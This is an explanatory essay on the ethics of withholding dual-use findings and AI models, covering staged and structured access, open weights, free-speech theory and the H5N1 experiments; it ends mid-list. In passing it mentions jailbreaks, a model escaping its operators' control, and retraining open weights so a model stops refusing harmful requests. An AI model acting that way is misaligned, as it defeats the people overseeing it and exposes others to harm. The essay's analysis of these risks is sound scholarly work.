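# The ethics of withholding dual-use research and AI models because of foreseen misuse

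## What it means to withhold a finding or a model

Some scientific findings and artificial intelligence (AI) models can be used to do great good or great harm. People who have such a finding or model sometimes withhold it, meaning that they choose not to share it fully, because they foresee that someone else would misuse it. The ethical question is when foreseen misuse is a good enough reason to withhold.

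In March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explained that Google would withhold the quantum circuits, which are the detailed instructions for the attack. Google instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check mathematically that the circuits exist without seeing them.

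Three months later, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and let only a small group of vetted partners use it. The government was tightening its oversight of new models at the time because it feared that foreign military intelligence might misuse them, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### Dual use and misuse

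A finding or tool is *dual use* if it can serve both good and harmful ends. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, acknowledged that a significant portion of the life sciences may have some dual-use potential. It therefore picked out a small subset, which it called "dual use research of concern". The label covers work whose "reasonably anticipated" results, judged by what scientists know at the time, include knowledge, products or technologies that someone else could "directly" misapply. The misapplication must threaten public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment or materiel (military equipment and supplies).

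The phrases "reasonably anticipated" and "directly" narrow the definition most. "Reasonably anticipated" ties the judgement to what people can foresee at the time, so a harm that nobody could have predicted does not count against the researcher. "Directly" excludes work that would become dangerous only after much more research. Guidance from UCF (2025), a university in Florida, quotes a later US policy that makes this explicit. Under that policy, the result must be open to misuse with "no, or only minor, modification", and the threat must be significant.

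The term "dual-use" predates its use in biology. Governments first worried about dual-use technologies and materials, which they controlled through measures such as export licences. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how concern shifted towards research itself, as seen in an influential 2004 US report on biotechnology and terrorism.

Misuse covers more than terrorism. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* counts any unethical or malicious application, civilian or military, and includes governments among the possible misusers. Misuse always involves a second party, which distinguishes it from malfunctions, another way AI can do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, treats the two separately. A criminal who uses a model to help with a cyberattack is misusing it, whereas a model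 that gives a doctor a false answer or escapes its operators' control is malfunctioning, which can happen even when everyone involved means well.

The ethics of withholding because of foreseen misuse concerns only cases where another person, such as a criminal, decides to use the released work to cause harm. These cases raise the questions of whether the developer is responsible for that person's decision and whether withholding the work would have prevented it. Vetting users for good intentions is a reasonable safeguard against misuse, but it does much less to prevent harm from a faulty model.

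### The range of choices

Withholding comes in degrees. For biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) set out many of them in *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools from its 2007 framework. Researchers are meant to use the tools to decide what to communicate, when and, in some cases, how to distribute it. The board started from openness and said that restriction "should be the rare exception rather than the rule".

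The most severe choice is not to do the work. NSABB told reviewers to consider modifying or stopping an experiment whose risks outweigh its benefits. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* defines the dual-use problem as arising from the creation of new knowledge as well as the spread of existing knowledge, so the range of choices includes not doing the research.

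The next form of withholding is secrecy, in which researchers do the work but don't tell anyone. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks and published nothing after a surprising and possibly hazardous result.

Redaction is a milder option, in which the author announces the result but leaves out the part that a misuser would most need, as Google did with its circuits. In 2013 researchers who believed they had discovered a new type of botulinum toxin asked to publish without its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed. An author can instead delay publishing the full result. NSABB wanted any delay to run to a "clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint", such as the point at which publication no longer carries the same risk. An author can also circulate the full finding to vetted readers on a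 "need to know" basis. The board thought this might be reasonable early in a project, when health or security officials need time to prepare, but it did not expect most journals to consider it.

This order of severity is rough, because a ten-year delay can keep more from the world than removing one table from a paper.

AI developers have further choices because people can use a model as well as read about it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. In a staged release, the developer puts out successive versions or gives more users access over time, and watches for harm between steps. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, putting out four sizes over nine months.

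Under controlled access, which some authors call structured access after *Structured access* (2022), the model stays on the developer's servers and people send it requests. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer can then enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and cut off their access. How much users may do varies. Some models can be reached only through a chat application, while others accept requests from outside programs. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own purposes.

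Developers can combine these methods. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a US developer, at first gave only a group of key partners access to Mythos, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, so that they could use it to secure critical software.

Releasing a model's weights openly is at the permissive end of the range, because anyone can then download the model and run it. The developer may still withhold the training data and code, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones.

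### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, software runs an enormous number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The weights contain what the model has learned. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are computer files that cost almost nothing to copy.

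Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer cannot reliably repair the copies either, since nobody has to install an update. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

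A government order can shut off a model that people use only through controlled access, but not one whose weights are already on thousands of private computers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. On 30 June, after the government had lifted the order, the company said it would begin restoring access the next day.

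Model weights can leak even when a developer withholds them. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before releasing the weights, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Silence, refusal and ban

It also matters who does the withholding. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) defines scientific censorship as any attempt to keep a scientific idea from its audience for reasons other than poor quality. The censors can be governments, institutions (including journals), individual colleagues, or scholars who silence themselves. This broad definition is useful for studying how much research goes unheard, but it groups together acts that need different ethical justifications. Ethical discussion is clearer if *censorship* refers only to withholding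 that someone else imposes on the author.

An author who decides to keep quiet does not override anyone's wish to speak, so silence is the easiest of these acts to justify. But people who would have benefited from the finding still lose something, and so may a funder who paid for a public result. Lewis and colleagues note that funders of the life sciences increasingly require researchers to make their data public.

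An editor who rejects a sound paper because readers might misuse it overrides the author, who can still submit it elsewhere. The editor needs a reason strong enough to outweigh the journal's usual purpose of publishing good work, and should state that reason openly. Clark and colleagues warn that a reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can disguise that objection as a concern about quality. They cite a study in which ethics boards rejected some proposals for faults, such as a small sample, that they accepted in otherwise identical proposals.

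A state's ban closes every outlet at once and carries legal penalties. It therefore needs legal authority and grounds that the people affected can examine and contest, as well as a sound judgement about risk.

The June order against Anthropic was a ban of this sort. The Commerce Department required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the two models to anyone, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called applying export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, and replied that other public models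 could find the same minor software flaws without one. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but a scientist whose paper the state had suppressed could reasonably ask for the same process.

Real cases often fall between these acts. When NSABB recommended against publishing two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus, a journal could in principle have ignored the advice. Delaying GPT-5.6 was formally OpenAI's own decision, but the government had asked for the delay in the same month that it shut down a competitor's models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to "the government picking the customers", as Reuters quotes him, but not to long safety testing. Whether such a delay counts as silence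 or as censorship depends largely on whether the developer could safely have refused.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for what makes a finding dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Lies and errors also do harm, but they fall outside the definition. Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not try to settle how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

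Some of the categories concern the form in which the danger travels:

- A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, even without the details. The thought that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all that a capable team needs.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something already public. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, an enemy searching for a weapon learns that viruses are a promising place to look.
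- A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can imitate, as with a bad role model whose conduct people copy without noticing.

Model weights fit this scheme loosely, since they are a tool, not a statement that can be true or false. The scheme also leaves out the audience. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same biological information may be hazardous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a lone terrorist does, because the terrorist lacks the money, equipment and practical skill to use it.

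The categories matter in practice because redaction removes the data but may leave the other hazards in place or make them worse. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is worth having. Something similar happened with Google's quantum circuits, as Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement, recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). The zero-knowledge proof kept the circuits hidden but showed every specialist that a solution existed, and the announcement drew new people to the problem. About two months later, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published a construction with similar resource requirements and a slight improvement on one of them.

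Gidney now thinks that Google should simply have published. But the case is a weak test of redaction in general, because Google's earlier papers, which Schrottenloher had read, already contained the key technique.

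## The view that speech may not be silenced for what listeners later do

Philosophers have mostly defended free speech with political and religious opinions in mind, rather than laboratory methods. Their arguments are still relevant to dual-use research because in both cases the state wants to silence a speaker to prevent harm by listeners. Many defenders of free speech hold that what listeners later do is rarely a good enough reason to silence someone.

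In an influential 1972 essay, reprinted as *A theory of freedom of expression* (Scanlon, 2003), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon acknowledged that this position can look irrational. He noted that any strong doctrine of free expression protects some acts even though they cause harms that would normally justify legal penalties. He thought the main task of a philosophical defence was to explain why such acts should be protected.

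### Mill and the corn dealer

John Stuart Mill gave the classic explanation in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that suppressing speech usually does more harm than allowing it. *On the Relation Between Chapters One and Two* points out that speech can still ruin reputations, cause anguish and persuade people to commit antisocial acts. But an opinion that censors think is false may be true, or partly true. Even a wholly false opinion is useful, because people who never have to answer it come to hold their own true beliefs as dogma.

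In his best-known example, Mill held that newspapers should be free to print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that newspaper readers, unlike the mob, have time to hear the other side before anyone acts.

US law draws a similar line. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court sided with a Ku Klux Klan leader who had organised a televised rally where speakers advocated violence against black Americans and Jews. According to the political theorist Jeffrey Howard's summary of the ruling in *Should we ban dangerous speech?* (Howard, 2018), the state must allow incendiary speech unless it is likely to trigger an imminent crime, because when no crime is imminent, people have time to reflect on the speech or argue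 against it.

Scholars disagree about how firmly Mill meant to protect speech. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, compares the protection to Mill's defence of free trade. On this reading, society has the authority to regulate speech but generally does better to leave it alone, except where the damage would be severe. Others think Mill meant the protection to be absolute, but even they take it to cover the expression of opinions and not uses of words such as fraud.

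Mill's remedy works better for opinions than for instructions. Given time, someone can show that corn dealers do not starve the poor, but nobody can refute a method that works, and further discussion may only improve it. Defenders can use the time to develop a vaccine or repair the software, but this may take years and depends on other people's labour. Howard, in *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech*, argues that people who recommend "more speech" against dangerous speech must explain who has to supply it and why that demand is fair. Someone who publishes a method of attack owes a similar explanation to the people who will have to build the defence.

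Mill's case also depends on what happens when information spreads. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, *Scanlon’s “A Theory of Freedom of Expression”*, question whether spreading the truth always makes people better off, and give secrets needed for national security as a possible exception. A follower of Mill must therefore estimate whether publication would help defenders more than attackers before settling a dual-use case.

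### Scanlon's principle

Scanlon wanted a protection that did not depend on such estimates. His "Millian Principle" concerns harms that would not have occurred without some act of expression. It forbids the state to count two kinds of these harms when it justifies a legal restriction:

- harm to people that consists in their coming to hold false beliefs because of the expression;
- harm from what people go on to do, if the expression contributed merely by leading them to think the act worth doing, or by making them more inclined to think so.

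Suppose a pamphlet convinces a reader that burning down laboratories is right, and the reader burns one down. Under the principle, the state may punish the arsonist but may not cite the fire as a reason to ban the pamphlet. The principle limits only the reasons the state may use to justify restricting speech, so the state could still act against the pamphlet on other grounds, such as libel.

Scanlon argues that a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They could not give the state the power to suppress arguments for breaking a law, because they need those arguments to judge whether the law deserves their obedience.

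Scanlon also appealed to ordinary ideas about responsibility. Someone who acts on another person's argument has considered it and judged it sufficient reason to act. In his view, this judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution, and the act becomes the listener's own.

Simpson (2013), in *Intellectual Agency and Responsibility for Belief in Free Speech Theory*, objects that people control their beliefs much less than such arguments assume. He concludes that the idea of people having "minds of their own" can do little to justify free speech. But he thinks it can still help lawmakers decide when to hold a speaker responsible for what a listener does, because people hold themselves accountable for their beliefs even if they did not choose them.

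### The nerve-gas recipe

Scanlon did not think all information should be protected. He imagined an inventor who discovers how anyone could make nerve gas in a kitchen and hands out the recipe. Scanlon thought the state could forbid this just as it could forbid handing out the gas. The recipe gives people who already want to kill a way of doing it but does not persuade anyone that killing is worthwhile, so the Millian Principle allows the state to treat the resulting deaths as a reason to ban it.

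Scanlon therefore distinguishes between giving people reasons to act and giving them means. The distinction is weaker than it looks, because a murderer who follows the recipe has also judged the murder worth committing. Scanlon has to say that this judgement supersedes the contribution of someone who supplied reasons but not that of someone who supplied means. The MIT notes test this with the question of whether people really consider someone who recommended a bank robbery less responsible than the getaway driver. If they do not, ordinary ideas about responsibility give the distinction little support.

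A scientific paper can supply both reasons and means, and an editor can sometimes separate them. In the botulinum case of 2013, the announcement gave health officials a reason to prepare, while the withheld genetic sequence might have helped someone make the toxin. In such a case, a censor can use Scanlon's distinction to decide what to remove. The distinction also fits the proportionality test that the Supreme Court of Canada set out in 1986, under which a restriction must impair the freedom "as little as possible". A ban on the whole paper would fail that test if removing the sequence were enough.

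In other cases, the same statement gives someone both a reason to act and the means to do it. The MIT notes use the example of telling a robber that a particular bank has lax security, which is a reason to choose that bank and also helps him rob it. Similarly, a finding that an existing vaccine fails against a certain strain of a virus shows health officials that they need a new vaccine, but also shows an attacker which strain to use. Redaction cannot help, because the dangerous part is the finding itself. Bostrom's idea hazards are often like this.

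A possible repair, suggested in the notes, is to distinguish pointing out reasons that someone already has from changing those reasons. The bank's security was already lax, so the informant only pointed it out. But the chemistry of nerve gas was also true before the inventor discovered it. Every true finding reveals something that was already the case, so this repair would protect the recipe too.

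A more workable test, which US biosecurity policy already uses, is how much a reader would still have to do before causing harm. But that is a matter of degree, and Scanlon wanted a line that would hold even when the expected harm was large.

The nerve-gas case is also easier than most dual-use cases, because the recipe has no good use. Information about means falls outside the Millian Principle, but that does not show that the state should ban it. Scanlon allowed the state to weigh the value of such expression against other goods. This is easy for the recipe, but it is the main difficulty with a paper that would help vaccine developers as well as attackers. Model weights are even harder to classify, since people run them instead of reading them.

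### Covered and protected speech

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer offers a way to organise these cases. He separates the question of whether a free-speech principle applies to an utterance from the question of whether the principle wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his three categories, with examples mostly from US law:

| Category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
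| Uncovered | The speech has little or nothing to do with the values behind free speech, so the state can restrict it easily if it does harm. | A threat or a bribe |
| Covered but unprotected | The speech has real value as free speech, but the harm is serious enough to justify restricting it. | Legal advice to a terrorist organisation |
| Covered and protected | The state may not restrict the speech because of its message, though it may set neutral rules, such as limits on noise at night. | Most communication |

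In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to criminalise advising a terrorist organisation, even on how to pursue its aims by peaceful, legal means. The case shows that a court can accept a ban on useful expert information because of who receives it.

The principle of free speech plausibly does not cover a nerve-gas recipe on a handbill, but it does cover a scientific paper, because a paper contributes to knowledge and lets readers check a claim for themselves, which are among the main reasons for protecting speech. A censor therefore has to show that a dangerous paper's harm outweighs its value. Calling the paper "a weapon" or "a blueprint" would skip that step by treating it as though it were not covered.

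The philosopher Matthew Kramer distrusts the whole scheme because it lets governments designate some speech as low in value. In *Hate-Speech Bans are at Odds with Central Principles of Liberalism*, Kramer (2024) would allow a ban on communication only where it is seriously wrong for reasons that do not depend on its being communication. A state could argue that handing out the recipe meets this condition, because arming murderers is wrong whether one gives them instructions or a weapon. That argument would be much harder to make against a researcher who publishes for other scientists.

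### The danger of giving anyone the power to censor

Another argument, which would apply even if some speech deserved no protection, is that a government with the power to censor is likely to misuse it. Simpson attributes a version of this to Schauer, who argued that governments deciding case by case tend to exaggerate the dangers of dissent and play down its benefits. Officials may also abuse the power deliberately to silence opponents.

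History supports this view. Governments have used sedition laws to suppress legitimate protest against wars. In *Watch What You Say*, Appiah (2025) recalls that the British Crown prosecuted Thomas Paine for *Rights of Man* in 1792 because it feared the book would encourage radicals to imitate the French Revolution. The prosecutor was especially worried about cheap editions. More recently, The Future of Free Speech (2026) announced a book in which Jacob Mchangama and Jeff Kosseff warn that democracies may undermine their own foundations by tightening controls on disinformation, hate speech and extremism.

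Howard, in *Free Speech and Hate Speech* (2019), observes that a mistaken speech law, unlike a mistaken tax law, may suppress the discussion that would expose the mistake. This problem is worse for a ban on a dangerous technical finding, because officials often cannot show the public their evidence without spreading the finding. A government could also label a finding dangerous because it was embarrassing, for instance if it exposed a flaw in the government's own systems.

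In other respects the argument is weaker for dual-use research than for political speech. A ruling party gains less from suppressing a toxin's genetic sequence than from suppressing an opponent's pamphlet. Legislators can also define a pathogen or a method more precisely than hatred or sedition, which leaves officials less discretion.

Fear of abuse is often a reason for a narrow law rather than no law. Even a well-meant ban can have *chilling effects*, where people avoid lawful speech because they are unsure what the law forbids. Some scholars would reduce these effects by punishing only speakers who specifically intend the harm. Such a rule might apply to an inventor who wanted people to make nerve gas, but it would apply to hardly any researchers, because those who foresee misuse rarely intend it. Nearly all scientists would therefore be safe from prosecution and would decide for themselves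 whether to publish.

### Scanlon's retreat and Howard's duty

Scanlon later gave up the strongest form of his principle. One objection, which Robert Amdur pressed in 1980, was that autonomous people have interests besides those they have as listeners. These include not being attacked by someone a speaker has incited, and people could reasonably ask the state to protect them from that.

By then Scanlon had begun to revise his view. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he considered the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders, and treated the right to free expression as a means of serving interests. According to Simpson, Scanlon stopped seeing autonomy as an inalienable right that rules out certain restrictions and came to see it as a good to promote. In his *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech* (2011), he called his early theory "mistaken in important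 respects".

Scanlon, in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), breaks a claim about a right into three parts: certain interests are very important; they are vulnerable unless people's powers and duties are limited in certain ways; and those limits are feasible, meaning that we have reason to accept the burdens they impose. The third part matters most for dual-use research. A released pathogen would mostly infect bystanders who neither wrote nor read the published research. If a rule protecting all publication exposed them to a grave enough risk, the burden might be too great, and the right would have to be drawn more narrowly.

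Howard goes further and asks what speakers owe other people. He begins *Should we ban dangerous speech?* with Dylann Roof, who murdered nine parishioners at a black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. In his manifesto, Roof pointed to the influence of a white supremacist website. Howard defines *dangerous speech* as speech that risks inspiring listeners to commit criminal violence. He argues that people have a moral duty to the innocent not to engage in it without a compelling reason.

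In *Free Speech and Hate Speech*, Howard rejects the obvious reply that the killer alone is to blame. He argues that if one person incites another to violence, both can be fully blameworthy, and the listener's failure to resist does not reduce the speaker's blame. This directly challenges Scanlon's claim that the listener's judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution.

A duty to keep quiet does not by itself justify a ban. Howard distinguishes a moral right to speak, which would make it seriously wrong to stop someone, from a legal right, which means only that the law protects the choice. The law might sensibly protect some speech that people have a duty to avoid, because the state could abuse the power to ban it or because arguing back might work better. According to the publisher's description of *Setting Fire to Reason* (2026), Howard still argues that moral duties limit free speech,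 but that how the law should reflect those limits depends on the particular restriction and the risk of abuse.

Howard's duty concerns speech that inspires violence, but the reasoning extends to speech that makes violence easier, because the victims have just as strong an interest in not dying. The main difference is that scientists, unlike preachers of hatred, often have a compelling reason to speak, since their findings may save lives. The duty therefore allows them to publish, provided that their reason is strong enough to justify the risk they impose on others and that they consider whether a redacted version would serve it as well.

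### What the free-speech case leaves to the author

Most of this tradition is about what a censor may do. Scanlon's principle bars a state from suppressing a paper merely because it might persuade readers to do harm. The principle gives the author no reason to publish, and an author who freely withholds a paper does not violate it. Withholding becomes a free-speech problem mainly when authors do it because they fear punishment.

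Free speech includes a right not to speak. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to pledge allegiance to the flag. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that such compulsion is wrong because it tries to interfere with the speaker's own thinking. A state would also need a justification for ordering a scientist to publish, although reporting facts is different from professing loyalty.

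Listeners do have a great deal at stake. The philosopher Joseph Raz suggests that people who had to choose between expressing their own views on a question and hearing everyone else's would choose to hear. This interest gives listeners a strong complaint against anyone who stops a willing speaker from reaching them, but it does not follow that an unwilling speaker owes them anything. Scanlon's early theory limited the authority of the state without giving individuals a right to information.

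A claim to publication must rest on something else, most plausibly need. If a researcher knows that a widely used product is unsafe, the people relying on it can reasonably demand a warning. Their claim extends to what they need to protect themselves, which may be much less than the full finding. After Google's quantum announcement, for example, cryptocurrency owners needed to know that they should move to stronger cryptography, but they did not need the attack circuits.

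A researcher who accepts money on condition of publishing the results has made the funder a promise, and withholding the results breaks it. That promise matters, but the funder cannot release the researcher from duties to people outside the agreement, such as the possible victims of an attack. A public funder also acts for taxpayers, who are among both the intended readers and the possible victims. The researcher at least owes the funder an honest account of what is being withheld and why. Funders can avoid much of the conflict by agreeing with researchers in advance on what will happen if a result proves dangerous.

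## Whether researchers answer for what others do with their findings

Researchers have to decide what to study and publish even when nobody else has the right to silence them. Some scientists have held that they may do this without considering how other people will use the results. The opposing view is that researchers answer for any misuse they can foresee.

Experiments on the H5N1 bird flu virus illustrate the disagreement. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, created variants that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets to predict how a virus will behave in people, so the variants might have been able to spread between people too. The findings might help scientists develop vaccines against a natural strain that acquired the same ability, but they might also help someone start a pandemic.

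### The case for ignoring use

In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas defines *scientific isolationism* as the view that people may make scientific decisions without morally appraising how others are likely to use the knowledge. Remarks by three famous scientists show its appeal.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists who built the first atomic bombs, said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He thought scientists argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. *Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana, 2011) quotes his view that nobody can be a scientist without believing it "of the highest value to share your knowledge". If knowledge is that valuable in itself, its uses may seem secondary.

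Marie Curie reminded an audience that when scientists discovered radium, nobody knew that hospitals would use it. She concluded that scientists should work for "the beauty of science" and leave usefulness to chance. Curie was defending research with no obvious benefit, but her reasoning also applies to harm, since a misuse can be as hard to predict as a cure.

The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin thought that people other than scientists should judge how findings are used. When *Time* magazine put an article about cruise missiles in its science section, he objected that missiles were technology and engineering, not science. He said the use and misuse of knowledge was "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". On this view, Fouchier only had to ask whether the flu experiment was sound and interesting, and could leave its uses and misuses to vaccine makers and security services.

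Isolationism is distinct from what Douglas calls *scientific libertarianism*, the claim that the state should leave scientists free to choose their own research, though the two often appear together and are easy to confuse. A libertarian would oppose government censorship of the flu papers, but this position, like the free-speech principles, does not settle whether Fouchier should submit one. A libertarian could also reject isolationism, believing that the state should stay out because scientists will weigh the risk of misuse themselves.

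### Knowledge compared with other tools

Douglas begins his reply by comparing researchers to manufacturers. Most of us think arms manufacturers should consider the risk of misuse before selling to a particular customer. We think the same about firms whose ordinary components could go into weapons, and about makers of household chemicals that criminals can turn into illegal drugs. Manufacturers sometimes answer that they do not intend the misuse and are not directly responsible for it. Douglas grants that this may weaken their obligation, but few people think it removes the obligation. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so isolationists need to explain why the researchers who produce it should be exempt.

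Researchers who publish openly cannot turn away suspicious readers the way an arms manufacturer can refuse a suspicious customer, so any assessment of the risk of misuse has to happen before publication. This difference strengthens the case against isolationism.

The value of knowledge does not justify the exemption. Douglas accepts that knowledge may be valuable for its own sake, but isolationists must show that, in all but extraordinary cases, this value outweighs the consequences of using the knowledge. If it did, societies should move vast sums from healthcare, education and defence into science, which hardly anyone believes. Understanding how bird flu adapts to mammals could be very valuable in itself without outweighing the harm of a pandemic.

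Uncertainty is a more serious problem. Researchers often do not know what they will find, and nobody knows who will use a finding or how. Douglas replies that some predictions are better than others. Misuse is more likely when there is a clear way to turn a result into a weapon and a group is known to want such a weapon. In the flu case, few steps separated the result from the danger, because the result was a method of making the virus more transmissible.

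Isolationists could still argue that use assessments are too unreliable to be worth making. Douglas answers with the case of a government deciding whether to let firms sell arms to rebels in a civil war. The long-term effects are very hard to predict, yet few people would let the government ignore them. The comparison is imperfect because virologists, unlike governments, have no intelligence services. It therefore supports Douglas's proposal for a specialist agency to advise scientists more than it supports leaving them to judge alone.

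Scientists also tend to apply the argument from uncertainty selectively. *The imagined scientist of science governance* describes an interview with a nanomedicine researcher who counted the distant medical benefits of his work but regarded its distant harms as speculation. The philosopher John Forge, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), points out that funding proposals often have to list possible applications. Researchers who can predict benefits well enough to apply for funding can usually try to predict harms too.

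### Leaving the judgement to others

Douglas then considers a weaker isolationism that exempts only individual researchers and research groups. Governments and funders would still have to consider how people will use the knowledge.

One argument for this version is that individuals have too little influence, since another laboratory would soon have produced the same result if Fouchier had stopped. Douglas doubts this and cites the pause that followed the flu experiments. In January 2012, the researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year although any of them could have broken it. A year may be long enough to write new rules or prepare defences. But the pause is better evidence of what a whole field can do than of what one scientist can do, because it worked only as long as all the researchers kept to it.

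Douglas's best argument for the weaker version is the *division of moral labour*, the idea that a society can sometimes achieve moral goals more efficiently by giving people different responsibilities. A defence lawyer works for the client and leaves it to the legal system to produce fair verdicts. Likewise, scientists could pursue the truth while public bodies assess the risk of misuse. This would avoid duplicated work, give the task to people with expertise in security, and let them assess whole kinds of research at once. This argument is also the most charitable reading of Guillemin's remark.

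But a division of labour works only if everyone does their part. Douglas observed in 2014 that ethics committees generally examined how researchers treated human subjects, and were not told to consider whether others might misuse the results. Most funders did not consider misuse either. If the politicians Guillemin relies on are not doing their job, scientists cannot use the division of labour as an excuse.

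Douglas thinks that even with good regulators, scientists should sometimes check the risks themselves. A quick assessment in the rare cases where the risk is clear and severe would take little effort and might prevent a disaster. Isolationism therefore still permits scientists to ignore misuse in most research, such as the study of comets' orbits. But that permission doesn't help Fouchier, because dual-use problems arise in exactly the cases it leaves out.

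Scientific institutions have largely come to the same conclusion. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes a 2005 statement, endorsed by the science academies of more than 60 countries, that "individual good conscience does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of research. The academies asked scientists to consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work. Such statements show what the profession expects of its members, though they do not settle which research is wrong.

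### When research or publication is wrong

Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, begin with a presumption in favour of research, because both knowledge and the freedom to seek it are good. They argue that the presumption fails for work intended to produce biological weapons for use or stockpiling, because these weapons inevitably strike civilians, their effects are hard to control, and they are cheap enough to encourage an arms race.

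Research with a good purpose is harder to judge. Miller and Selgelid think it is presumably wrong to proceed if the work is very likely to lead to substantial loss of life. In less extreme cases, they weigh the danger against the benefits, as expected-value theorists do, but they also consider rights and justice. They discuss a stricter proposal by the researcher Susan Wright, who argued that nobody has a reasonable justification for creating an engineered virus without evidence of a threat from that virus. They agree that some evidence is necessary, but ask how much is enough and whether the new organism would be more dangerous than the threat it was meant to counter. Both questions apply to the flu experiments. H5N1 was already infecting people, but nobody knew whether an airborne form would ever arise naturally.

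Miller and Selgelid regard free inquiry as a human right. They argue that this right includes communicating results, because people inquire by reasoning with one another. An academic may therefore publish work that damages the country's trade or diplomatic relations, much as a judge may make a ruling that damages the economy. But the right to life can override the right to inquire. A censor would need to show that the particular project carries a high risk of misuse, since a general fear of terrorism is not enough.

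In one hypothetical example, a researcher finds an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. The researcher should not publish until a vaccine or treatment is widely available, but can confidentially tell the scientists who need to develop it. This example shows that the right to publish has limits, but not where they lie, because it assumes that publication would do far more harm than good, which was disputed in the case of the flu papers.

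In real cases, they would consider censoring or redacting only findings that people could use directly to cause harm, a test that US biosecurity policy also uses. The flu method seems to meet this test, since a skilled laboratory could repeat it.

Ian Ramshaw, who worked on an experiment that produced an unexpectedly lethal mousepox virus, objected that censorship comes too late because the literature already contains plenty of dangerous information. Miller and Selgelid reply that a future paper may be more dangerous than anything already published. They add that scattered findings are less useful to an attacker than a text that collects them and explains how to use them.

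### Whether good intentions excuse

Fouchier and Kawaoka did not want anyone to start a pandemic. Some philosophers think that this matters a great deal. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, which grew out of Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, it can be permissible to cause a foreseen harm that it would be wrong to intend. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, gives four conditions:

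- The act itself must be good or morally neutral.
- The agent must not intend the bad effect.
- The good effect must come directly from the act and not from the bad effect.
- The good effect must be important enough to compensate for the bad one.

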